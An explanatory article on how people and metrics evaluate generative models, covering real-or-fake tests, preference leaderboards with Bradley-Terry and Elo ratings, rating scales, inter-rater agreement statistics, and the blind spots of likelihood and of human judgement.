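# Human judgement of generated samples, and what two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional data lose

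## Generated samples and the properties they are judged on

A generative model is a machine-learning model that learns from a dataset and produces new items resembling it. Examples include image generators, speech synthesisers, chatbots, and models that produce protein structures or artificial patient records. Developers often ask people to judge the quality of generated pictures, speech and prose. They also use automatic metrics, which are formulas that score a batch of output, and they judge a metric partly by how well it agrees with human verdicts. People cannot judge some data, such as measurements of thousands of genes, by looking, listening or reading. Researchers then tend to compress the data into a two-dimensional scatter plot and inspect the plot, but the compression loses or distorts some of the information.

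### A model of handwritten digits

A dataset of handwritten digits, 0 to 9, might contain scans of 28 by 28 grey pixels. Each scan is then a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel's brightness. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026), the notes to an MIT course, describes most things a model might generate in the same way, as lists of numbers. A colour image takes height times width times three numbers, because every pixel needs a red, a green and a blue value. A video multiplies that by the number of frames, and a simple description of a molecule gives three coordinates for each atom. Text is the main exception, since models usually handle it as a string of discrete symbols.

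Nearly all possible lists of 784 numbers look like television static. A tiny share look like digits, and some of those are common (a plain upright 1) while others are rare (a 7 with a hook and a crossbar). The data distribution assigns a likelihood to every possible list, high for common digits, low for rare ones and almost zero for static. Holderrieth and Erives use it to replace the subjective question of how good an image is with the question of how likely it is. Generating a digit means drawing one from this distribution. A sample is one such item, whether a model produced it or it came from the real data.

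Nobody has the distribution itself, so the dataset, a finite number of draws from it, serves as a stand-in. Larger datasets represent the distribution better. After training, many current models turn a list of random numbers step by step into an item, such as a digit, and each new list gives a new item. Some also accept a request, such as "a 7", and then draw from the narrower distribution of sevens.

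Matching the distribution of the real data is a stronger requirement for a model's samples than looking right. If a tenth of the real digits are fours, and a third of those fours have an open top, then over many draws about a tenth of the output should be fours, and about a third of those should be open. The match also has to hold for combinations of pixels. A model could fill in each pixel separately, picking at random from the brightness values that pixel takes in the dataset. Each pixel on its own would then vary exactly as it does in the real scans, but every image would be grey speckle, because a 4 depends on how its pixels fit together. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances* (Bischoff, Darcher et al., 2024) illustrates this with a drawing of three distributions that have the same average and spread along each axis but plainly different shapes.

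### Fidelity, diversity and memorisation

A model can fail to match the data distribution in more than one way, and a single overall score doesn't show which. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) and *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) group these failures in almost the same way, under fidelity, diversity and copying from the training data.

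Fidelity is how closely individual samples resemble real items. A digit model lacks it when its output is blurred, because even if a reader can guess that a smudge is a 7, it doesn't look like real handwriting. Averaging can cause this problem, as King (2026) explains with an example from speech in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*. A speaker may stress any of the three words in "I like apples", but the average of those three renditions is something no speaker would say. Averaging many handwritten 7s similarly blurs their different slants, hooks and crossbars into grey. The remedy King describes is to draw one valid rendition at random, which makes the system unpredictable.

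Fidelity is always relative to a dataset, so a coarse sample is faithful if the training scans are coarse. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019), which presents a test in which people sort real images from generated ones, points out that some collections of real photographs look less realistic than others, for instance because of low resolution. A generated picture that people take for real more readily than the photographs in such a collection has met only a low standard.

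Diversity is how much of the variety in the real data the samples cover. Suppose the model writes only the digit 1, in crisp and plausible handwriting. Each sample would pass inspection, but the other nine digits would never appear. Engineers call this mode collapse, where a mode is one of the clusters around which the data concentrate. Milder cases are harder to spot, such as a model that writes all ten digits but never puts a crossbar on a 7. Someone who sees one image at a time cannot notice missing variety, because diversity is a property of the whole set.

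A model can also produce every kind of real sample but in the wrong proportions. Alaa and colleagues imagine a collection of cat pictures that are mostly of orange tabbies and calicos, with a few exotic caracals. One model produces too many tabbies and misses part of the real variety. Another produces every kind of cat in the collection, but mostly caracals. The second model would get a perfect score if it were checked only for whether each kind appears, although anyone who looked through a few hundred of its pictures would get a badly wrong idea of the real cats.

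Memorisation is producing copies or near-copies of training items. In the extreme case, a program learns nothing and simply stores every training image and returns one at random. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) describe such a lookup table in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, and its images look convincing because they are real. Alaa and colleagues observe that resampling the training data can achieve perfect fidelity and diversity without truly generating anything. Memorisation makes a model of digits useless, but a model of patient records that memorises also discloses the records of actual patients. Stein and colleagues mention a related worry about models that developers trained on unlicensed material.

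Near-copies make the boundary hard to draw. If a stored 7 is shifted one pixel to the right, a reader still sees the same 7, but many of its 784 pixel values have changed. The usual check is to show each generated image beside the closest training image, with closeness measured pixel by pixel. Theis and colleagues warn that a model that stores slightly transformed training images can easily pass this check.

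### People as the gold standard

In medicine, a gold standard is the best test available under reasonable conditions, even if it is imperfect. *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?* (Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from dentistry. A very fine X-ray scan can serve as the gold standard for finding decay between the back teeth because examination of the enamel under a microscope has confirmed its accuracy. The paper reserves "ground truth" for reference values that people agree to rely on but have not checked or cannot check.

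By that distinction, human verdicts on realism look more like ground truth, since no instrument can measure whether a face looks real. The literature on generative models does not observe the distinction. Stein and colleagues call people the "ground truth" for the realism of a single image. Zhou and colleagues present their test as a gold standard, and *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that human evaluation is still treated as the gold standard for long generated texts, especially in fields that demand expertise, such as health care and law. In practice, both terms mean the measurement that researchers treat as correct and use to check other measurements. For example, when developers let a language model grade texts in place of people, they check its grades against human ones.

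People judge generated samples partly because they are the audience. King notes that generated text, images and video are generally intended for human consumption. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, a guide for reviewers of research papers, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) say that because listeners are typically the end users, a paper on speech synthesis should include a test with human listeners or justify its absence. A flaw that no listener can hear hardly matters in an audiobook. This argument applies only to samples meant for people, so it gives them no special authority to judge artificial patient records made to train a diagnostic program. Theis and colleagues hold more generally that researchers should evaluate a model directly on the application they intend it for.

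The other reason is that likelihood, the obvious mathematical alternative, often cannot be computed. To use it, a statistician would set some real digits aside before training, compute how probable the trained model makes each of them, and prefer the model with the higher average, usually on a logarithmic scale. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, separates explicit models, which have a likelihood function, from implicit models, which only provide a way to produce samples. The best-known implicit models are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. A GAN can generate digits but provides no way to calculate how probable it makes any particular digit. Models such as variational autoencoders fall between the two. Borji counts them as explicit, although their training may maximise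 only a lower bound on the likelihood, while Alaa and colleagues list them among the models without a tractable likelihood.

Even where the number is available, it reveals little about how the samples look. Theis and colleagues show this with a short argument that carries over to the digits. Let *p* be an excellent model and *q* a model that produces pure static. Build a third model that draws from *p* one time in a hundred and from *q* the other ninety-nine times. The probability it gives to any image *x* is at least 0.01 *p*(*x*), so on the logarithmic scale

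log [0.01 *p*(*x*) + 0.99 *q*(*x*)] ≥ log *p*(*x*) − log 100.

Producing static 99% of the time therefore lowers a model's log-likelihood by at most log 100, or about 4.61. This reduction stays fixed, while log-likelihoods grow with the number of pixels. Over 784 pixels it is less than 0.006 per pixel, and for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the log-likelihoods of competing models can differ by thousands. A model with terrible samples can therefore have an excellent likelihood. Conversely, the lookup table produces perfect-looking samples but has a very poor likelihood on digits it has not stored.

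Human judgement of single samples is a gold standard only for fidelity, whether people rate quality on a scale or choose between "real" and "generated". Borji grants that fooling a person can seem the ultimate test, but objects that it may favour models that memorise or that concentrate on a narrow part of the data. The lookup table and the model that writes only ones would both do well on it. Stein and colleagues therefore treat their human judges as an authority on realism, but not on diversity or memorisation.

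### Dimensions, and data that nobody can look at

The dimension of an item is the number of values that describe it. A digit scan has 784 dimensions. The largest face photographs that Zhou and colleagues use are in colour and 1,024 pixels on each side, so each has 3,145,728 dimensions. People can still see at once if an ear is missing from such a photograph. Bischoff and colleagues accept looking and listening as a good first check on generated images and audio.

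A person can judge the photograph but not a gene-expression profile or a medical time series, even though these can contain far fewer numbers. A gene-expression profile records how active each gene is in a tissue sample or a single cell. It has one number per gene, or roughly 20,000 for the protein-coding genes of a human. A time series with 30 variables might hold hourly readings from a patient in intensive care over two days. That is 1,440 numbers, less than a two-thousandth of what the photograph contains.

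How well people can judge a sample depends heavily on whether its values have an arrangement that human senses can use, not just on the number of dimensions. Scrambling the pixels of a face photograph by a fixed rule preserves all its dimensions and information, but nobody could then tell whether it shows a real face. A gene-expression profile has this problem from the start, since no ordering of the genes turns the numbers into a picture. The intensive-care series is a little easier to judge. It can be drawn as 30 curves, and a doctor may well notice an impossible heart rate, but it is much harder to see whether all 30 curves rise and fall together as they do in real patients.

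A person can judge an image by looking at it, but not the numbers that many automatic metrics use in its place. Instead of comparing pixels, these metrics pass each image through a neural network and compare feature vectors, the lists of numbers by which the network represents the images. According to Stein and colleagues, the usual network is Inception-V3, which was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes and produces feature vectors with 2,048 entries.

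If each item had only two values, this difficulty would disappear, because one could plot the real items as blue dots and the generated ones as orange dots. Orange dots far from any blue ones would suggest poor fidelity, blue regions without orange would suggest poor diversity, and orange dots exactly on top of blue ones would suggest memorisation. Theis and colleagues agree that visual inspection can work well in low dimensions, but caution that this intuition misleads when the data has many dimensions. Researchers who want such a picture of genes, time series or feature vectors usually reduce the data to two dimensions first, most often with one of three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the items onto the two perpendicular directions along which they vary most. t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) moves points around until close neighbours in the full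 data tend to be close neighbours in the plot. Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) links each item to its nearest neighbours in the full data and lays out the resulting network in the plane.

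## How rating experiments turn judgements into scores

In the three main kinds of rating experiment, people label each item as real or generated, choose the better of two samples, or rate each sample on a scale. A formula then turns these judgements into one score per model. Scores from different kinds of experiment are not interchangeable, because the raters answered different questions.

### Sorting real from generated

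In a real-or-fake test, raters see one item at a time and label it "real" or "fake". The model's score is the human error rate, the share of real and generated items that raters label wrongly, so a more convincing model gets a higher score.

HYPE, a 2019 test by Zhou and colleagues, is a carefully documented example, although image generators are now far better than the GANs it measured. It has a timed and an untimed version. The timed version uses a method from perception research to measure how long people must see an image before they can tell whether it is real. After a short countdown, an image appears briefly. Four distorted "mask" images follow, for 30 milliseconds each, to keep the rater from studying an afterimage. The rater then answers and immediately learns whether the answer was right.

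The first image stays up for 500 milliseconds. Right answers shorten the next exposure and wrong answers lengthen it, between limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. Psychologists call this an adaptive staircase, and here it aims for the exposure at which a rater is right 75% of the time. A staircase balances at that point if each wrong answer lengthens the exposure by three times as much as each right answer shortens it, because one error then cancels three right answers. (Zhou and colleagues print the steps the other way round, as 10 milliseconds up and 30 down. That would balance at 25% and is probably a slip.)

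Each rater completes three staircases of 150 images, half of them real. The most frequent exposure time in each staircase is its result, and the rater's threshold is the average of the three results. Zhou and colleagues tested this method on GANs trained on CelebA-64, a collection of celebrity faces shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Raters' thresholds averaged 439 milliseconds for faces from StyleGAN and 364 milliseconds for those from ProGAN. The averages for BEGAN and WGAN-GP were both near the 100-millisecond minimum, so the timed test could not separate those two models.

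The timed test takes each rater about an hour and costs about $360 per model, while the untimed version takes ten minutes and costs about $60. Raters in the untimed version see 50 real and 50 generated images, can spend as long as they like on each, and are told that half are real. Zhou and colleagues disclosed the proportion because they recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers could have figured it out and shared it on forums.

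Careless raters are a particular danger in this design because someone who clicks at random, or answers "real" every time, gets half the images wrong, which is the same error rate a perfect model would produce. Raters therefore had to pass a qualification test first, correctly classifying at least 65% of 50 real images and 65% of 50 images generated by several GANs. Zhou and colleagues put the chance of passing by guessing at one in a thousand. They then paid raters two cents for each correct answer. The scores thus describe motivated people with some skill at the task, and the general public might make more mistakes.

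Thirty qualified raters judged each model, with a fresh group for every model. The untimed results for the CelebA-64 faces were as follows.

| Model | Human error rate | Errors on generated images | Errors on real images | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 50.7% | 62.2% | 39.3% | 48.2–53.1% |
| ProGAN | 40.3% | 46.2% | 34.4% | 38.5–42.0% |
| BEGAN | 10.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% | 7.2–13.3% |
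| WGAN-GP | 3.8% | 1.7% | 5.9% | 3.2–5.7% |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, a way to estimate how much a score would change with different raters. A computer draws 30 raters at random from the original 30, putting each one back after the draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the error rate for this group, repeats the process 10,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. When Zhou and colleagues varied the number of raters, the interval began to level off at about 30, so they recommend that number.

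As the generated faces improve, raters make more errors on both real and generated images. They lose the cues that distinguished the two groups and begin to suspect real photographs as well.

StyleGAN's score is slightly above 50%, the error rate expected from guessing. Let *f* be the share of generated images that raters call real, and *r* the share of real images that they call fake. With equal numbers of both, the error rate is (*f* + *r*)/2. This exceeds 50% exactly when *f* > 1 − *r*, meaning that raters call generated images real more often than they call real images real. Zhou and colleagues call this hyper-realism. Raters answered "real" for 62.2% of StyleGAN's faces and 60.7% of the real ones. The difference is tiny and the score's interval includes 50%, so the result is consistent with raters who could not tell the faces apart and tended to answer "real".

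A model that matched the data distribution exactly would score 50%, so it makes little sense to treat higher scores as better above that point, as Zhou and colleagues do. A score of 80% would mean that raters could separate generated faces from photographs quite well but had swapped the labels, perhaps because the generated faces were smoother or better lit.

The error rate also depends heavily on the dataset. StyleGAN scored only 27.6% on FFHQ, a collection of faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. BigGAN, which generates many kinds of object, scored about 20% on lemons and about 2% on baseball players. StyleGAN's score fell to 19.0% without the truncation trick, which keeps the model's random inputs close to their average and so produces more typical faces with less variety. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by giving up diversity, and the raters had little chance of noticing the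 loss.

### Choosing between two samples

A real-or-fake test cannot rank two models that have both reached 50%, and it doesn't suit requests such as "a fox reading a newspaper on the moon", for which no real photograph exists. Researchers can instead show a rater two samples side by side, usually from two models given the same request, and ask which is better. The rater doesn't see the models' names and chooses A, B or, in many studies, a tie.

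Raters need to know what "better" means, and recent studies often ask them about one quality at a time. In *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), raters compared two images on how well they matched the request, on perceptual quality or on aesthetic quality. When judging the match, they received a checklist of everything the request had specified and an instruction to ignore style. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) used a similar procedure for written descriptions of pictures. Raters received instructions not to reward an answer merely for being long, and a computer shuffled the order of the answers.

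With only two systems, the simplest score is the win rate. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary chatbot answers with small interactive web pages that a language model built for each question. They recruited 428 people, all with degrees and experience of such tasks, had three of them judge each pair, and took the majority verdict. Against text answers from the chatbot Claude 3.7, the interactive pages won 84% of the comparisons, lost 12% and tied 4%.

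Win rates stop working when there are many models. Forty models make 780 possible pairs, some of which may never meet, and a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look stronger than it is. Most leaderboards therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. It gives every competitor a single strength. If models A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

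If A and its opponent are equally strong, the probability that A wins is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's advantage grows. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A model gains more from beating a strong opponent than from beating a weak one, because the formula accounts for the opponent's strength.

Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the scale of the Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings. On that scale,

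P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

Suppose voters prefer A to B 64% of the time. The odds are 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78 to 1, and the difference in ratings is 400 × log₁₀(1.78), or almost exactly 100 points. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a win rate of 76%, and one of 400 points to 91%. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 500 to every rating would not change the predicted win rates. The scale's starting point is therefore a convention, and a rating of 1,200 on one leaderboard need not match 1,200 on another.

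The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single number can describe each competitor's quality. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, it predicts that A will beat C in 76%, even if nobody has compared them. It can therefore rank forty models using votes on only a fraction of the possible pairs. But if voters preferred A to B for its colours, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its humour, no set of scores could reproduce these circular preferences, and the circularity could not be seen in the ratings.

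People often call these ratings "Elo scores", although Elo's procedure is different. A chess federation adjusts two players' ratings after each game, so the result depends partly on the order of the games. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order makes no difference, as noted in TTS Arena's *Ranking*, a guide to a leaderboard for speech synthesisers.

The choice of rating system can affect the ranking. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that compared several. Glicko, a system from competitive gaming, tended to give the most consistent results, especially when some models had many more comparisons than others. Bradley-Terry could also be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Elo's results depended strongly on how users set it up.

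Votes can also record more than a win or a loss. NVIDIA documents an evaluation tool in which raters choose among five degrees of preference, which count as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. A slight preference then changes the ratings less than a strong one, and if a rater judges both samples bad, both models' ratings fall.

### Public voting leaderboards

The best-known use of this method is Arena, a public website formerly called LMArena and, before that, Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request for a text or an image, and two anonymous models respond. The visitor votes for one of the responses and only then learns which models produced them. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

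According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before its rating is stable enough to publish. Publicly available models generally have equal chances of selection, but Arena shows new and leading ones more often. It weights votes differently to keep this from skewing the results. It can also add terms to the Bradley-Terry formula to account for known voter habits, such as a preference for the response on the left.

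By 16 December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) had collected 3,846,390 votes on 37 image generators. An OpenAI model led with a rating of 1,264, plus or minus 7, and two Google models tied for second with 1,235. The 29-point gap means that voters would pick the leader over either Google model only about 54% of the time. Given the intervals around the ratings, the model in fifth place could have ranked anywhere from fourth to tenth.

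Text ratings have similar intervals. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source ranking software, includes an example with votes on chatbots. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124 points and a 95% interval about 13 points wide. An earlier preview of the same model had 1,098 points and an interval 32 points wide. TTS Arena ranks speech models by the lower end of their intervals, so that a new model cannot take first place on a few lucky votes.

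*Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes a more controlled version in use in late 2026. The firm writes the requests itself and spreads them evenly over uses such as advertising and game design, and over abilities such as drawing hands or rendering text. Each model makes one image per request at its default settings. The firm screens the voters, gives them short hints about what to look for, and requires them to spend a minimum time with each image before voting. It fixes the score of the model FLUX.2 [dev] at 1,000 points and measures all others against it.

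Every month the firm also retires requests on which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance. This keeps the test informative, but it probably also widens the gaps between ratings, since the remaining requests are those on which models differ. The firm cautions that its intervals may be slightly too narrow, because the calculation treats every vote as independent, while votes from the same person or on the same request may be correlated.

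Leads on different leaderboards are therefore hard to compare. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reports that in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 led Arena's image ranking by over 240 points, which corresponds to winning about 80% of votes against the runner-up. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the model's score was revised in early May to reflect Arena's full user base. In June, GPT Image 2 was also first on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, but by only 74 points, or about 60% of votes. The two sites had different voters and requests, and they tested the model at different settings.

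### Marking samples on a scale

A preference shows which of two samples is better but not whether either is good. To find that out, researchers ask raters to mark samples on a scale, most often from 1 to 5, and average the marks to get a mean opinion score. Raters can also mark several qualities of a sample separately, which helps a developer identify what is wrong with it.

Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues (2026) describe such an experiment in unusual detail in *TextCanvasBench*. They studied images that contain a lot of writing, such as posters, slides and infographics. They chose 100 requests (50 in English and 50 in Chinese) from a larger collection, favouring those that called for more text. Nine image generators each produced one image per request, for a total of 900 images.

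Six graduate students who read both languages did the marking. After a joint briefing on the criteria, they worked separately and did not discuss their verdicts. The raters saw the full request, a list of the words that the image should contain, and the images in random order without the models' names. They gave every image four marks:

- Glyph structure: whether the letters and characters are intact and legible.
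- Textual correctness: whether words are missing, altered, repeated or added.
- Layout and style: whether position, reading order, size, colour and font follow the request.
- Semantic alignment: whether the image conveys the required facts and connects the text to the right objects.

A mark of 1 meant severe failure, 3 meant partial fulfilment and 5 meant full or almost full success. The instructions also ruled out some deductions. For example, raters were not to take off marks for layout and style because a design was not to their taste, and a spelling mistake affected semantic alignment only if it changed the meaning.

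Three of the students marked each image, for a total of 10,800 marks. To score a model, Zhaoqianqian and colleagues averaged the three raters' marks for each image, then the four qualities with equal weight, and then the 50 requests in each language. They ranked the nine models by these scores. They also used bootstrapping to compare this ranking with an automatic one, but resampled the requests instead of the raters. Their interval therefore shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of requests, while HYPE's intervals show how much a score depends on who judged it. With only six raters, all graduate students, the choice of raters could matter here as well.

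Averaging hides disagreement between raters. An image with marks of 1, 3 and 5 gets the same score as one with three 3s. Averaging also treats the steps of the scale as equal, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 4 to 5, but nothing in the instructions guarantees that raters use the scale this way. Weighting the four qualities equally is also a choice. A designer who needs a poster with no spelling mistakes might count textual correctness far more than layout.

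Studies with less specialised raters try to make the scale easier to use. In a *TerraVis* (2026) experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether generated images were consistent with how the world works. They first said whether they could see any violation, then gave a mark from 1 to 5. In *KnowVis* (2026), raters studied examples and borderline cases, and had to pass a test against reference marks before their own marks counted.

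### How far raters agree

In a real-or-fake test, the researchers know which images are real, so they can count mistakes. Preferences and marks have no correct answers to check against, but researchers can still check whether raters give the same verdict on the same item. If they don't, the average may be a poor measure of the sample.

The percentage of items on which raters agree can be misleading, because raters sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two people classify 100 images as "real" or "fake" and agree on 80 of them, and each answers "real" 80% of the time. If they answered at random in those proportions, both would say "real" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both would say "fake" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would therefore agree on 68% of the images by chance alone.

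Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement that the raters achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the example, κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the two people had each answered "real" only half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

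Cohen's kappa is for two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, and Chen and colleagues obtained 0.525 with it for their comparison of chat answers and interactive pages. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible still. It can handle any number of raters, including raters who skip some of the items, and it starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

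Observed disagreement is the average difference between two verdicts on the same item, and expected disagreement is the average difference between two verdicts drawn at random from the verdicts on all items. In the example, the two people disagree on 20% of the images. Their pooled verdicts are 160 "real" and 40 "fake", and two verdicts drawn at random from that pool differ 32.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.200/0.322, or about 0.38, almost the same as kappa.

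In *RealityBench* (2026), a study of how well AI models can document physical work, raters judged whether video frames met certain requirements. Their verdicts matched 90% of the time on frames of equipment labels, but only 78% of the time on frames used to judge whether wiring was adequate. Most of that gap disappears after correcting for chance agreement, with alpha at 0.58 for the labels and 0.56 for the wiring.

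Alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement. For categories such as "real" and "fake", the nominal version considers only whether two verdicts match. For marks from 1 to 5, the ordinal version counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. In *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), four experts marked how well 500 images matched their requests. The ordinal alpha was 0.848 and the nominal alpha was 0.585 for the same marks. The experts often differed by a point but seldom by much more. The marks in *KnowVis* followed a similar pattern, with all three raters in full agreement 57% of the time and at most one point apart in another 30%.

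Zhaoqianqian and colleagues used the ordinal version. Agreement was highest for glyph structure in English (0.783) and lowest for layout and style in English (0.622). This is plausible because a broken letter is easier to recognise than a layout that does not match the request.

Alpha can be low even when raters are careful, because the items they judge are similar in quality. *LogiStory* (2026) had 30 people judge illustrated stories from eight systems. Alpha for aesthetic appeal was 0.60 across all eight systems but 0.86 across only four of them. *LogiStory* attributes the lower figure to systems whose pictures looked alike. Expected disagreement grows when items differ more in quality, so the same small differences of opinion lower alpha less. A researcher could therefore raise alpha by adding a few very poor images, even though the raters would be no better at judging the rest.

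There is also no common standard for good agreement. Chen and colleagues call their agreement of 0.525 moderate, while *TerraVis* describes alphas of 0.686 and 0.513 on two sets of requests as high agreement.

Even when individual raters agree only moderately, their average can be reliable. Pramanik and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in the marks that comes from real differences between the images rather than from the raters. It was 0.890 for a single expert's marks and 0.970 for the average of all four experts' marks. Averaging helps because one rater's harshness offsets another's leniency, but it cannot remove an error that all the raters share.

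## What raters miss and where they disagree

Averaging many raters' verdicts cannot reveal a flaw that none of them could see, such as missing variety or copied training images. Raters also disagree about visible flaws, and a sample's length or tone can sway them.

### What single samples cannot show

Even a rater with perfect knowledge of the real data can miss that a model leaves out most of it. If the real data consist of 1,000 equally common faces, one model might generate all of them equally often and another only one of them. A rater who knows every real face but nothing about the models can do no better than answer "real" each time. Half the faces in the test are generated, so the error rate is 50% for both models. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) make this argument in general form in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. To detect the omission,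 the rater would also have to know what the model never generates.

Likelihood has the opposite weakness, since replacing 99% of a good model's output with static lowers the log-likelihood by at most log 100. Theis and colleagues also replace the static with training images from a lookup table, so that at least 99% of the samples look real. The log-likelihood is again at most log 100 below the good model's. Almost any model can therefore gain realistic samples with little loss of likelihood, so a good result on one measure is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

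It would be natural to conclude that likelihood is the faulty measure, since it tolerates a model that mostly produces static. Theis and colleagues answer that such a model can still be useful. Suppose it has to fill in the missing half of a digit. What matters then is how much weight the mixture gives to its good component *p*, and how much to the static *q*, once it has the visible pixels *x*. The weight on the good component is

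α = 1 / (1 + 99 *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)).

If *p* makes the visible pixels e¹⁰⁰ times as probable as *q* does, which is a modest ratio for an image, α differs from 1 by less than one part in 10⁴¹. The mixture would therefore complete the digit as well as the good model alone, even though anyone who looked at the mixture's samples would reject it.

A model's training objective affects which weakness it has. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round cloud of points to data with several clusters. When they maximised likelihood, the cloud stretched over all the clusters and the empty space between them. When they minimised either of two other measures of mismatch, one of them related to the GAN objective, the cloud covered one cluster and missed the rest. Rating experiments favour the second result because every sample from it is plausible.

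Theis and colleagues cite some contrary evidence, a 2013 experiment in which models with higher likelihoods were also better at fooling human observers. However, the experiment used small image patches and only models trained to maximise likelihood. The relationship may not hold between models with different training objectives, which are the models people most often want to compare.

### Combining ratings with the model's own probabilities

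Hashimoto and colleagues propose to supply the information that raters lack. Their method, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), asks how well an ideal classifier could separate human sentences from generated ones. If a test contains equal numbers of both, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person wrote sentence *y* as

*p*_human(*y*) / [*p*_human(*y*) + *p*_model(*y*)].

The ideal classifier therefore needs only a sentence's probability in human writing and its probability under the model. A language model provides the second directly. As a substitute for the first, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowd workers to rate how typical each sentence was and averaged the ratings. They checked this substitute on short sentences from Reddit, where the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of a sentence's actual frequency.

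Each sentence then becomes a point with two coordinates, its average rating and its log-probability under the model divided by its length. A simple program uses each point's 16 nearest neighbours to guess whether a person or the model wrote the sentence. HUSE is twice the program's error rate, so 1 means that the program can't tell the two groups apart and 0 means that it separates them perfectly. The same procedure with the ratings alone gives a quality score. The diversity score is 1 + HUSE − quality, so it falls when the model's probabilities help the program detect a difference that the ratings did not show.

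Hashimoto and colleagues used this to study temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a language model favours likely words. At a temperature of 1, the model draws words with the probabilities it learned. At 0.7, it raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results. If three possible words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, they become about 69%, 26% and 5%, and over a whole sentence unusual wordings become rare.

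| Task | Temperature | Quality (ratings only) | HUSE | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Chat replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chat replies | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Lowering the temperature improved the model's headlines, by the ratings alone, from mediocre to nearly indistinguishable from a journalist's. But HUSE fell by half, because the model had almost stopped producing many headlines that journalists do write. One of these said that the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, had shaken up their "front office". The model gave this phrase a very low probability because it is an unusual way to refer to a president and general manager. The truncation trick similarly raised the human error rate for generated faces but reduced their variety.

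HUSE should also detect a model that only repeats its training sentences, because such a model gives new human sentences a probability of zero. But it requires the model's probabilities, which GANs do not have and which the operators of commercial systems may not disclose. A low score proves that a model's output differs from human writing, but a high score could mean only that the ratings were too crude to detect the difference. Hashimoto and colleagues tested only single sentences, and they needed at least 20 raters per sentence for hard cases.

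### Asking people about diversity

People can judge diversity if they see many samples at once. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed raters two sets of images made from the same request, such as "an image of an apple", and asked which set was more diverse in a named attribute, such as colour. Before answering, raters counted the different colours in each set. They could also call the sets equally diverse or say they could not answer.

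The details of this procedure came from a pilot study on sets with known answers. When the question did not name an attribute, raters chose the expected answer only 30% of the time for sets of four images and 27% for sets of eight. Naming the attribute raised this to 83% and 53%, and adding the counting step raised the figure for sets of eight to 78%. The low results without an attribute are partly due to the vague question, since a rater could reasonably find eight different red objects more varied than eight apples of different colours. Raters also counted only three or four types in a set of chairs that the answer key treated as diverse, apparently because metal, iron and aluminium chairs look much the same.

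In the main study, Albuquerque and colleagues compared five image generators on 86 combinations of an object and an attribute. Each generator made 20 images per request, which the researchers grouped at random into sets of eight, and five people judged each pair of sets. The raters agreed closely for a judgement that sounds subjective, with Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 for every pair of models. The researchers took the most common verdict on each pair of sets, used these verdicts to decide which model won on each object, and tested whether the number of wins could be due to chance. With 86 objects and no ties, a model would need at least 53 wins to pass this test.

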